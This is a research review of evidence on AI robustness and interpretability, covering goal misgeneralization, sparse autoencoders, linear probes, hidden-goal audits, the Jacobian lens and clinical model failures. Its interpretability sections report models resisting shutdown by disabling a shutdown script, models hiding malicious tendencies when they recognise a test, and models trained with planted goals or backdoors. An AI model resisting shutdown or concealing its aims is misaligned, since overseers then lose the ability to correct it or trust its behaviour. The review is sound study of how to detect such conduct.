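This difference matters for catastrophic risk because nobody can collect millions of examples of AI systems with more influence than any has yet had. Developers can simulate some such situations, but they have to think of them first, and a capable model may notice the simulation. If most of the measured gain comes from having seen the test domain before, it is weak evidence about how models will behave in unprecedented conditions. CLIP trained on photographs still generalized to renditions to some degree, so at least part of the gain is real.

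This also limits what a funder can learn today from the 2020 comparison of specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could test a network on a domain left out of its training because they knew which images it was trained on. If a model was trained on much of the web, researchers have to filter the training data and retrain the model before they know that any domain is new to it.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

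If general progress improves many safety scores, a developer could present a more powerful model as a safer one. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of whom worked at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, examined how often that could happen and which safety tests measure something other than capability.

They began with a table of scores for 26 chatbots on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled each test's scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. Each model's value on this combination is its capability score. The combination captured 70.8% of the variation in the table, so the score is a fair but far from complete summary of a model's results.

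They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%. If four models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, the correlation would be 80%. Ren and colleagues called anything under 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. For image models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

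| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Reasoning questions chosen to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| Misspelt, reworded or otherwise altered questions | 65.5% |
| Altered questions with stronger alterations | 45.8% |
| Prompts meant to get past a chatbot's safeguards (three sets) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Natural photographs that an older classifier got wrong | 97.9% |
| Photographs with small, deliberately harmful changes | −41.8% |

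More capable models were more robust in some ways but not others. The test using difficult photographs has become almost another measure of general accuracy. (Dan Hendrycks, who helped create that test in 2019, also co-wrote *Safetywashing*.) But more capable chatbots were no better at resisting prompts designed to defeat their safeguards, and perhaps somewhat worse. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers work on problems that persist as models improve and leave the rest to general progress. On that view, a robustness problem with few researchers may not deserve more, because larger models will solve it anyway.

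That is sensible advice for choosing projects, but a high correlation across existing models doesn't show that a new method would add nothing. Before CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, yet CLIP did much better on ImageNetV2 than this pattern implied. To judge a method, one should compare the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle, but they doubt that researchers and companies will follow such a rule once a score becomes popular.

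The result also depends as much on the choice of test as on the topic. Ren and colleagues measured how well models' confidence matched their accuracy, which matters for any system that should defer when unsure. Across language models, one common measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and another had 20.1%. A funder might dismiss a research topic based on the first measure but support it based on the second.

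The negative figures are uncertain. With 26 models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would typically be about 20 percentage points away from zero by chance, so −28.4% could easily be noise. Many of the models also came from the same families, which makes the effective sample smaller. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlation could differ for newer systems because developers can change how well a model resists misuse by training it differently or adding separate classifiers.

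Finally, a safety property that improves as a side effect of capability is still a safety property. A car that recognises more stop signs is safer in that respect, even if the improvement came from general progress. Ren and colleagues answer that the same progress can raise other risks. They tested models for knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and scored a model higher the less it knew. These scores had correlations with capability of −81.1% to −87.5%, meaning that more capable models tended to know more. A model can therefore become both more reliable in ordinary use and more dangerous if misused, which a single robustness score would not show.

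### Adversarial robustness after image classifiers

Researchers have published many improvements in adversarial robustness, and Taori and colleagues wrote in 2020 that recent years had brought substantial progress on artificial changes to images, including adversarial ones. That progress started from a very low level. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) noted that an adversary could often reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. *Position* (2025), by Javier Rando and colleagues, is much less favourable about the field, arguing that progress has been slow even on small changes to images, the simplest form of the problem, and that poor evaluations have often held it back. Rando and colleagues expect language models to be harder still because a chatbot, unlike an image classifier, has no single well-defined task to secure. Researchers therefore struggle to agree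 on what counts as a failure, let alone prevent it or compare defences. The 2026 version of the paper is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. This is a strong claim, and it is an argument from researchers in the field rather than a measurement, but it fits the finding that more capable chatbots were not clearly better at resisting attempts to defeat their safeguards.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

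Goal misgeneralization is closer to the catastrophe that Karnofsky described than a misread drawing is. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, demonstrated it in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent could still cross the level skilfully, but it tended to miss the coin and carry on to the end.

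The reward was correct, but in training "get the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same behaviour, so the agent's experience did not show which one it should learn. Similarly, the training data for Taylor and colleagues' tank detector did not separate tanks from sunshine.

Varied data helped here too. As Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in more of the training levels, the agent pursued the wrong goal less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. This limited variation was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level during testing. That result is more encouraging than the results on drawings.

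However, the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position. The developers of a more general system would have to notice every pair of goals that coincide in training but diverge later. They would probably find the obvious pairs, but the worry about advanced AI concerns pairs that nobody notices, and CoinRun cannot show how common those would be.

Another approach lets the agent keep learning after conditions change. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin after it continued learning in the new levels without any reward. This is easier than pursuing the right goal as soon as conditions change, because the agent could first gather experience in the new levels. Failing a few levels of a game does no harm, but a system with influence over a power grid might not be able to make mistakes safely while it learns.

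Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher, and his collaborators used CoinRun and a similar maze game to test whether an agent could instead detect the change and ask for help. Sophisticated methods for out-of-distribution detection were ineffective. A simple rule that the agent should ask for help after working on a level for a while without solving it did better. Plaut considers designing detectors for this kind of shift a major open problem.

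The likely reason is that the walls, enemies and coin in the new levels all look familiar, and only the coin's position relative to the end of the level has changed. Detectors developed for image classification are better suited to finding inputs that look different from the rest, such as a knee X-ray among chest X-rays.

The simple rule works partly because the level does not end until the agent collects the coin. If the agent runs to the wall without it, time passes and the rule triggers a request for help. An assistant that books a flight to the wrong city finishes promptly, so a time limit would not catch the mistake. The experiment is good evidence against relying on the existing detectors, but weak evidence that a time limit would work outside games like these.

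Researchers have made some progress on what an agent should do after detecting a problem, a question Amodei and colleagues had considered mostly unexplored. Plaut and his collaborators devised an algorithm that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. In their mathematical model, its performance approaches the mentor's over time, while the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero. The proof, like the guarantee Taylor and colleagues discussed, depends on assumptions, including that a mentor is available to answer.

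The group also tried a much simpler method with language-model agents. They added an instruction saying that the agent could quit, and should do so if it could not rule out harmful consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.4 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The instruction therefore improves safety with little loss of helpfulness when an agent is trying to follow its instructions. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, so he proposes using these methods during training, not to catch an agent that is already working against its developers.

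## Experiments on interpretability

An agent that misreports its uncertainty would defeat any safeguard that relies on what it tells people. Interpretability researchers hope to avoid this problem by examining a model's internals as well as its answers. An experiment might show that a method helps people understand a model better, performs a practical task better than a simpler tool, or would protect against a model that conceals its aims. A method can do one of these without the others, and most of the careful comparisons concern practical tasks.

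### Saliency maps

By 2018 researchers had many ways to make saliency maps, and often judged them by eye. These maps are pictures of influential pixels, which DeGrave and colleagues later used on chest X-rays. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through the layers until nothing it had learned remained. In another, they shuffled the labels on the training images before training a new network. That network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should look very different after either change.

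The simplest map shows the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the network's score for a category such as "bird" and x is the value of one pixel. It measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. For a model that just adds two weighted pixels, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so scrambling the weights has to change the map. Gradient maps passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer.

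Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed, no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. The method discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, which makes the maps crisp. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in an image without using a trained model.

Some other methods were misleading in a subtler way. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. After several blocks of the network were randomized, this method's maps still showed the outline of a bird, although the pattern of positive and negative values was now unrelated to the original. The multiplication explains much of this. A black pixel has the value zero, so its score is zero whatever the gradient is. For a white digit on a black background, the map will show the digit even if the gradients are pure noise.

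Adebayo and colleagues showed that some popular tools gave people a picture of the input but little understanding of the model. Passing their tests doesn't prove that a saliency map is accurate, since a map can change with the model and still misrepresent it. DeGrave and colleagues ran a more convincing experiment, in which swapping the left and right markers between X-rays changed the model's predictions. Even a perfect map would show only which parts of an image matter, which helps in debugging a classifier but offers little protection against a system that is hiding a plan.

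### DARPA's user studies

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that the programme carried out its plan to test explanations on people. But when a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory later reviewed papers on explainable AI, it found that researchers often had not tested their methods on people.

The DARPA studies had about 12,700 participants, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides that Matt Turek presented for the agency in 2021. About 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make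 performance worse.

The most encouraging result for safety is that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases, the situations in which a supervisor most needs help. However, Turek gives no effect sizes for these findings, so they do not show how many errors a supervisor would catch.

Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested understanding more directly. They built a system that explained its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing radiologists well-chosen examples from its training data. The radiologists could then predict the system's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition, so they had learned something about the system itself, presumably including some of its mistakes.

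Another experiment came closer to the problem of hidden behaviour. An attacker can tamper with a classifier's training so that it works normally until it meets a trigger, such as a patch of a certain colour. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that helps people find and test possible triggers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool outperformed automated detectors. The team also found that an attacker does not need the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model. The tool protects against one kind of concealment, but a trigger in an image classifier is a fixed association, while a capable model with concealed aims could change its behaviour in response to inspection.

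The programme also improved capabilities slightly. A technique called guided zoom uses explanations to check whether a classifier is relying on the right parts of an image, then corrects the classifier's first guess. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. This counted as a success because DARPA wanted more accurate classifiers, but it has little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

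### How a sparse autoencoder works

Mechanistic interpretability starts from the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Researchers often cannot read these directly, because one concept may be spread over many of them and one number may contribute to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller piece of machine learning that tries to separate the concepts. The procedure has five steps:

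1. Run a large amount of text through a language model. For each token (a word or part of a word), record the activity at one layer as a list of numbers, x.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers call the entries latents, or features if they seem to correspond to real concepts.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild x from the few latents that are active. Each latent i has its own direction, dᵢ, and the reconstruction is x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where b is a constant.
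4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the reconstruction accurate while using few latents.
5. People or language models look at the text that activates each latent most strongly and give it a name.

In a common version, the quantity that training minimises is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents and λ is the amount each one adds to the loss. Other versions penalise the total size of the latents or fix the number that may be active.

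Suppose λ is 0.3 and some activity consists of a strong contribution of size 5 and a faint one of size 0.5 at right angles to it. Using a latent for each gives a perfect reconstruction and a loss of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Leaving out the faint one adds an error of 0.5² = 0.25 but removes a penalty of 0.3, so the loss falls to 0.55. Training therefore favours dropping the faint contribution, even if it is the one a safety researcher cares about.

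The penalty has another weakness. It depends on how many latents are active on average, so it treats one latent that fires on half of all tokens the same as two that each fire on a quarter. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that common designs produce latents that fire very often and seem to have no clear meaning. If pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i fires, they replaced the usual penalty, proportional to Σ pᵢ, with one proportional to

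Σ (pᵢ + pᵢ² / p₀)

With p₀ = 0.1, the single frequently active latent incurs a penalty of 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0, while the two less active ones incur a combined penalty of 1.75. The penalty largely eliminated frequently active latents but slightly reduced accuracy. It may not have brought the latents closer to the model's own concepts, and a commenter objected that some real features might fire often.

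Researchers usually score latents by having a language model describe each latent and then testing how well the description predicts the latent's activity on new text. Smith and colleagues pointed out that a simple average of these scores can mislead. An autoencoder could score well because thousands of its latents each detect one pair of words and are easy to describe, even if a few uninterpretable latents account for most of its activity. They therefore recommend giving more weight to latents that fire more often.

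Reconstruction error has a worse problem, which is that the same activity can be rebuilt from many different sets of directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this directly by training four modern kinds of autoencoder on artificial data made from known features. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained around 71% of the variance. Features in real language models may be easier to find, but good reconstruction is not enough to show that anyone has understood the model.

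### Searching for a planted goal

Audits are another way to test understanding. In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues further trained a language model to have a hidden goal, then had other researchers who did not know the goal try to find it. The experimenters could tell whether an audit had succeeded because they knew the right answer, which nobody would know for an ordinary model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls this a test of exactly what interpretability aims for, and lists extracting a hidden goal as one use of sparse autoencoders.

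However, the auditors also had a dataset that included some of the documents used to plant the goal. These were a small fraction of the dataset but obviously suspicious, so Google DeepMind considered some of the solutions little more than a sophisticated search of the text. In an online discussion of DeepMind's results, Marks agreed that searching the data by meaning was a good alternative. He concluded that people could understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised.

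The audit therefore shows that sparse autoencoders can help investigators, but it is weaker evidence that the investigators needed to look inside the model. It is also more relevant to concealed aims than the saliency tests are, because the auditors were looking for a goal rather than a mistake. A goal that emerged by accident during training might leave no documents that describe it. DeepMind's team thought it highly unclear whether the document-search solutions would work in a real case.

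### Comparisons with simpler methods

DeepMind's team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and wanted to test whether they were useful on a task with objectively scorable results. Smith and colleagues chose to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Some harmless requests contained dangerous text but only asked the chatbot to count the words or repeat the text in capitals. The test used different jailbreaks and harmless instructions from those in training.

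The simple alternative was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds the results, and flags harmful intent if the total is high enough. The team expected a linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and expected a detector built from a few meaningful latents to work better under new conditions.

Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the detectors built from autoencoder latents. It scored 1.0 on familiar examples and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, on the measure that Zech and colleagues used for their pneumonia network, where 1 is perfect. The best single latent did much worse. Detectors that used about 20 latents did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

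Part of the reason is that the autoencoders discarded useful information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activity instead of the original scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar examples but only 0.002 lower on familiar ones, so an ordinary test on familiar examples would barely have shown the loss.

The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before running the comparison. The linear probe outperformed the autoencoders, but part of its excellent score came from this cleanup, since it would probably have learned the differences otherwise.

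*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, using 113 datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and telling whether one sentence follows from another. The paper focused on difficult conditions in which meaningful features should help: very few examples, unbalanced categories, wrong labels and changes in the data.

To avoid trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever did best on the test, the researchers imagined a practitioner who has five ordinary methods and picks the one that scores highest on separate validation data. They then added autoencoder detectors to the choices and checked whether the practitioner's test scores improved. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce data or unbalanced categories,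 average performance did not meaningfully improve. For wrong labels and changed data, where validation scores would mislead the practitioner, the researchers compared one autoencoder detector directly with an ordinary one, and it did no better.

An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues could not obtain its dataset, but they showed how a weak comparison can produce such a result. Autoencoder detectors beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token of a text. When the autoencoder detectors used every token and the ordinary methods still used only the last, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods also had a good way to use every token.

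Some of their failures also cast doubt on the labels given to latents. One latent, which apparently detected mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English sentences containing that phrase. On French translations of those sentences, it scored 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase. Another latent distinguished Italian places from others almost perfectly (0.989), but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone monitoring a latent labelled "deception" could be misled in the same ways, because the latent might not respond to an unfamiliar form of deception or the label might be wrong.

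The latents were again useful for exposing bad data. One fired on ungrammatical sentences in a well-known collection, including many labelled as correct. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the result differed from the label for 25% of them. On the mislabelled examples, this latent did considerably better than an ordinary detector. But the ordinary detector could also find suspicious labels, so finding them didn't require an autoencoder.

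The two sets of results are not fully independent, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. However, Kantamneni's team wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had wanted the autoencoders to win, but the promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong alternative. Smith and colleagues also cite work by another organisation, Apollo Research, in which linear probes beat autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour. By contrast, Google DeepMind mentions a study in which autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, though not when all the text was in English.

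### What the comparisons leave open

Marks objected that these experiments did not test the main claims people make for sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce detectors that generalise better than a linear probe. The experiments tested the idea that detectors work better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and that idea might be false for reasons unrelated to autoencoders. Smith and colleagues had raised a similar doubt, suggesting that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts in the model.

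Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied to Marks that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so it still counts against autoencoders if a simpler tool does it and they do not. He also relied on other failures, including attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models. He thought that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them.

Linear probes need labelled examples, and this limitation matters more for concealed aims. Marks gave the example of a model that might be reporting either what it thinks is true or what it thinks people believe is true. If both lead to the same answer in all the available data, nobody can label examples that separate them. The problem is the same as with the coin and the end of the level, with the truth corresponding to the coin and people's beliefs to the end of the level. He sees the main value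 of interpretability in cases like this, where a person could inspect the features a model relies on and judge which ones it should not be using.

Marks's own best demonstration was modest. In earlier work, he and his colleagues corrected a classifier that had wrongly learned to use gender. They did this by removing features related to gender, without any data labelled by gender. Somebody later found that simply deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks said that this made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems, but did not weaken his argument for why it might be needed. Another participant doubted that it would be needed often if developers put as much effort into creating suitable data as into interpretability.

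These studies therefore provide good evidence that linear probes are a useful tool, which a company could run cheaply to spot users asking for harmful help. The studies provide much less evidence that probes can protect against the model itself, because people can read and label harmful requests but may be unable to recognise any example of a model's concealed aim.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

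After these results, DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders. By December 2025, it had also moved away from the larger ambition of reverse-engineering neural networks, as Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team thought it had made tactical errors. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error without knowing how much error was acceptable or what a better trade-off would make possible.

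Under the new approach, a project starts with an aim that would help make very advanced AI safe, such as finding hidden goals in future systems. The researchers then choose a task they can measure today that seems likely to track progress towards that aim. They try the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt and reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and develop a more complicated method only if these fail. Researchers can instead follow their curiosity for a limited period, often about two weeks, but then have to find a task that tests whether their findings are real.

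The team's study of a model resisting shutdown shows how this works. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems on a computer, and learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions came first. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took precedence, it always complied. (Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted with the same instruction.)

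That is real understanding, since the explanation predicted what a change would do, and the researchers got it without needing to look inside the model. But the method relies on the model's written reasoning reflecting why it acted. A model that was deliberately hiding its reasons might write something else, which would make the case for looking inside it much stronger.

When a model's internals are useful, the simplest way of using them may still be best. To test how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved when it did not recognise a test, Anthropic's researchers measured the difference in the model's internal activity between two contrasting prompts, then subtracted it while the model worked. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing, did no better. Google DeepMind classes Anthropic's work as using a model's internals for control, because the researchers could change the behaviour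 with a very incomplete understanding of what caused it.

The team still thinks autoencoders are good at finding things nobody was looking for. In one project it supervised, researchers studying false answers came across latents that seemed to indicate whether the model recognised a person or thing. When they altered these latents, the model made up facts about something unfamiliar, or answered "I don't know" to an easy question. This is better evidence that the researchers understood the latents than a plausible label would be, because they changed the supposed cause and saw the expected effect.

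Google DeepMind also warns that measurable tasks can be misleading. A lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly considers lying would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception. The team's approach makes it easier to tell whether a method works on current models, but researchers choosing a task must still guess what dangerous models will be like. Some members of the team disagree about how much open-ended research to give up, since important discoveries may come from work with no obvious use.

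### Reading what a model is disposed to say

The most ambitious recent result comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens. This method turns a model's internal activity into a short list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, even if it never produces them.

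The method measures how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the final layer. If h(ℓ, t) is the activity at layer ℓ for the token in position t, then the lens for that layer is

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a thousand varied prompts. Multiplying the activity by J(ℓ) estimates what it would contribute to the final layer. The model's output step then converts this estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers read the highest-scoring tokens.

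The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. Suppose adding a little of a pattern of activity changes the score for "bug" by 3, 2 and 4 in three prompts, and the score for "tomorrow" by 6, −3 and −3. The averages are 3 and 0. The pattern generally makes the model more likely to mention a bug, so "bug" appears in the lens and "tomorrow" does not. An older method, the logit lens, skips this calculation and treats every layer as if it represented information the same way as the last one, which produces unreadable results in earlier layers.

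When Sonnet 4.5 read some faulty code, the lens showed that the model had registered a bug before mentioning it. The lens also showed the model recognising suspicious search results as an attempt to slip it instructions. Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the kind of activity the lens detects. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They conclude that this activity works somewhat like a shared workspace, holding a few concepts that many parts of the network can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the thoughts people can describe and control, rather than to the brain activity that adjusts their posture. The researchers take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

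The suppression experiment is evidence that researchers understand something about how the model works, because the workspace theory predicts which abilities suppression should impair. The theory is far from a complete account of the model, since most of the model's features lie outside the workspace.

Several of the examples concern concealment. In safety tests, the lens showed words that the model's answers did not mention, such as "leverage" and "manipulation". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised a test. When the researchers removed the activity behind these words, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. They also examined two models trained to misbehave. In one that tended to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

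This goes further towards protection than a detector for harmful requests, because the words concern the model's own plans and nobody had to label examples of them first. But the two models were deliberately built to misbehave, and it is easier to recognise "trick" as important when one already knows what the model does. A stricter test would give the lens to auditors who did not know, compare them with auditors who could only question the model or read its written reasoning, and include some models with no hidden misbehaviour. It would also count false alarms, since a well-behaved model may have "manipulation" in its workspace because it is processing a text about manipulation.

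Training could also change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the activity behind those words largely undid the improvement, so the words and the behaviour were connected in this case. A developer who trained a model until the lens looked reassuring would need to repeat that test, because the training might have changed the words without changing the behaviour.

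For now, a positive result from the lens is more informative than a negative one. The lens works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers have extensions for longer phrases, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. If "secretly" appears while a model is writing code, somebody should read the code carefully, but even if it doesn't appear, the model may still be planning something that no single token expresses.

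## Robustness and interpretability in commercial use

Most companies that use interpretability are worried about mistakes they can't explain in their models, rather than about a concealed plan. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. They believed it was the first study of how organisations use explanations in practice. The explanations went mainly to the engineers who had built the models and used them for debugging, and few reached the people affected by the models' decisions.

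About 20 of the interviewees were data scientists who did not yet use explanations, and about 30 described how organisations used them. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field, so the sample probably overrepresents organisations already interested in the subject. Bhatt and colleagues summarise eight uses. Engineers received the explanations in five, and loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators received them in the other three. No borrower or patient received an explanation in any of the eight.

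### What the explanations contain

The most common explanation was a list of the inputs that mattered most to a decision, usually measured by Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the amount it changes a prediction, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a lender's model predicts a default risk of 10% for a typical applicant, 20% for one with a short credit history, 30% for one with a missed payment and 50% for one with both. The short history adds 10 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 15 points. The missed payment adds 20 or 30, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the full 40-point rise, a property researchers call completeness. This was the test applied to the explanations for loan officers.

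Even a complete explanation can mislead. An applicant who read that their short history added 15 points might expect a longer one to subtract 15, but in this example it would subtract 20. This matters less to an engineer who only wants to know whether the model relies on sensible information.

Organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to outsiders. Some explanations took too long to compute, and some risked revealing private data. Many conflicted with experts' judgement, partly because the models had learned accidental correlations. Such explanations are awkward to show customers, but they help engineers see where to look for faults. The shortcuts in the chest X-ray classifiers were also accidental correlations, so debugging with explanations can make a model more robust.

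No interviewee reported deploying a method that explains a model as a whole. Such methods were probably more relevant to catastrophic risk than those that explain single decisions, because a concealed aim might not show in the explanation of any one decision.

The data scientists who did not yet use explanations wanted help with debugging, and several also wanted an alert when a model's data drifted from its training data. One organisation could already measure the drift but could not tell which changes affected the model. Fiddler Labs, which sells software for explaining and monitoring models, led these interviews, so it was partly asking about demand for its own product. Customers can benefit from such software, or from Goodfire's interpretability tools, without asking whether a model has aims of its own.

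The balance between engineers and customers may have changed since 2019, when few firms used large language models. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), which draws on interviews with people in industry and universities, still describes practitioners' views as having received limited attention, and refers to challenges that hinder the use of explanations. In finance, researchers interviewed 20 people between April and November 2025 for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026). They asked what explanations people could get from the systems they worked with, and for which tasks explanations mattered more. Studies this small can show how people use explanations, but not how many firms provide them.

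### Explanations for regulators

Law creates demand for explanations beyond what engineers need. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Some firms that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations partly to comply with current or expected rules. One needed to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another wanted to answer complaints.

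Banks also had to satisfy their own auditors. Under SR 11-7, US supervisory guidance on the use of models, financial organisations checked whether a model's design was sound, monitored it in use and compared its predictions with actual outcomes. Data scientists wanted to use explanations to check the design. They also wanted to test how much small changes to a model's inputs changed its outputs, because an unexpectedly large change can be a sign of instability.

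A regulator has given firms a reason to run this robustness test. It would help catch a lending model that rejects an applicant over a trivial difference in income, but would be much less useful for detecting a model that behaves consistently during an audit and differently afterwards.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model scored 0.63 (guessing would score 0.5), which they called substantially worse than Epic had reported.

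Some of that gap may have come from how sepsis was defined rather than from a change of hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. The researchers instead wanted to predict when patients became ill.

Distribution shift seems to have played a part. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's scores in several outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors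 often order these because they already suspect an infection, so part of the model's apparent skill may have come from this shortcut.

Epic released a second version in 2022. The first had used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the second combines many decision trees, trains on local data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better at every site.

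| Health system | New version's score | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

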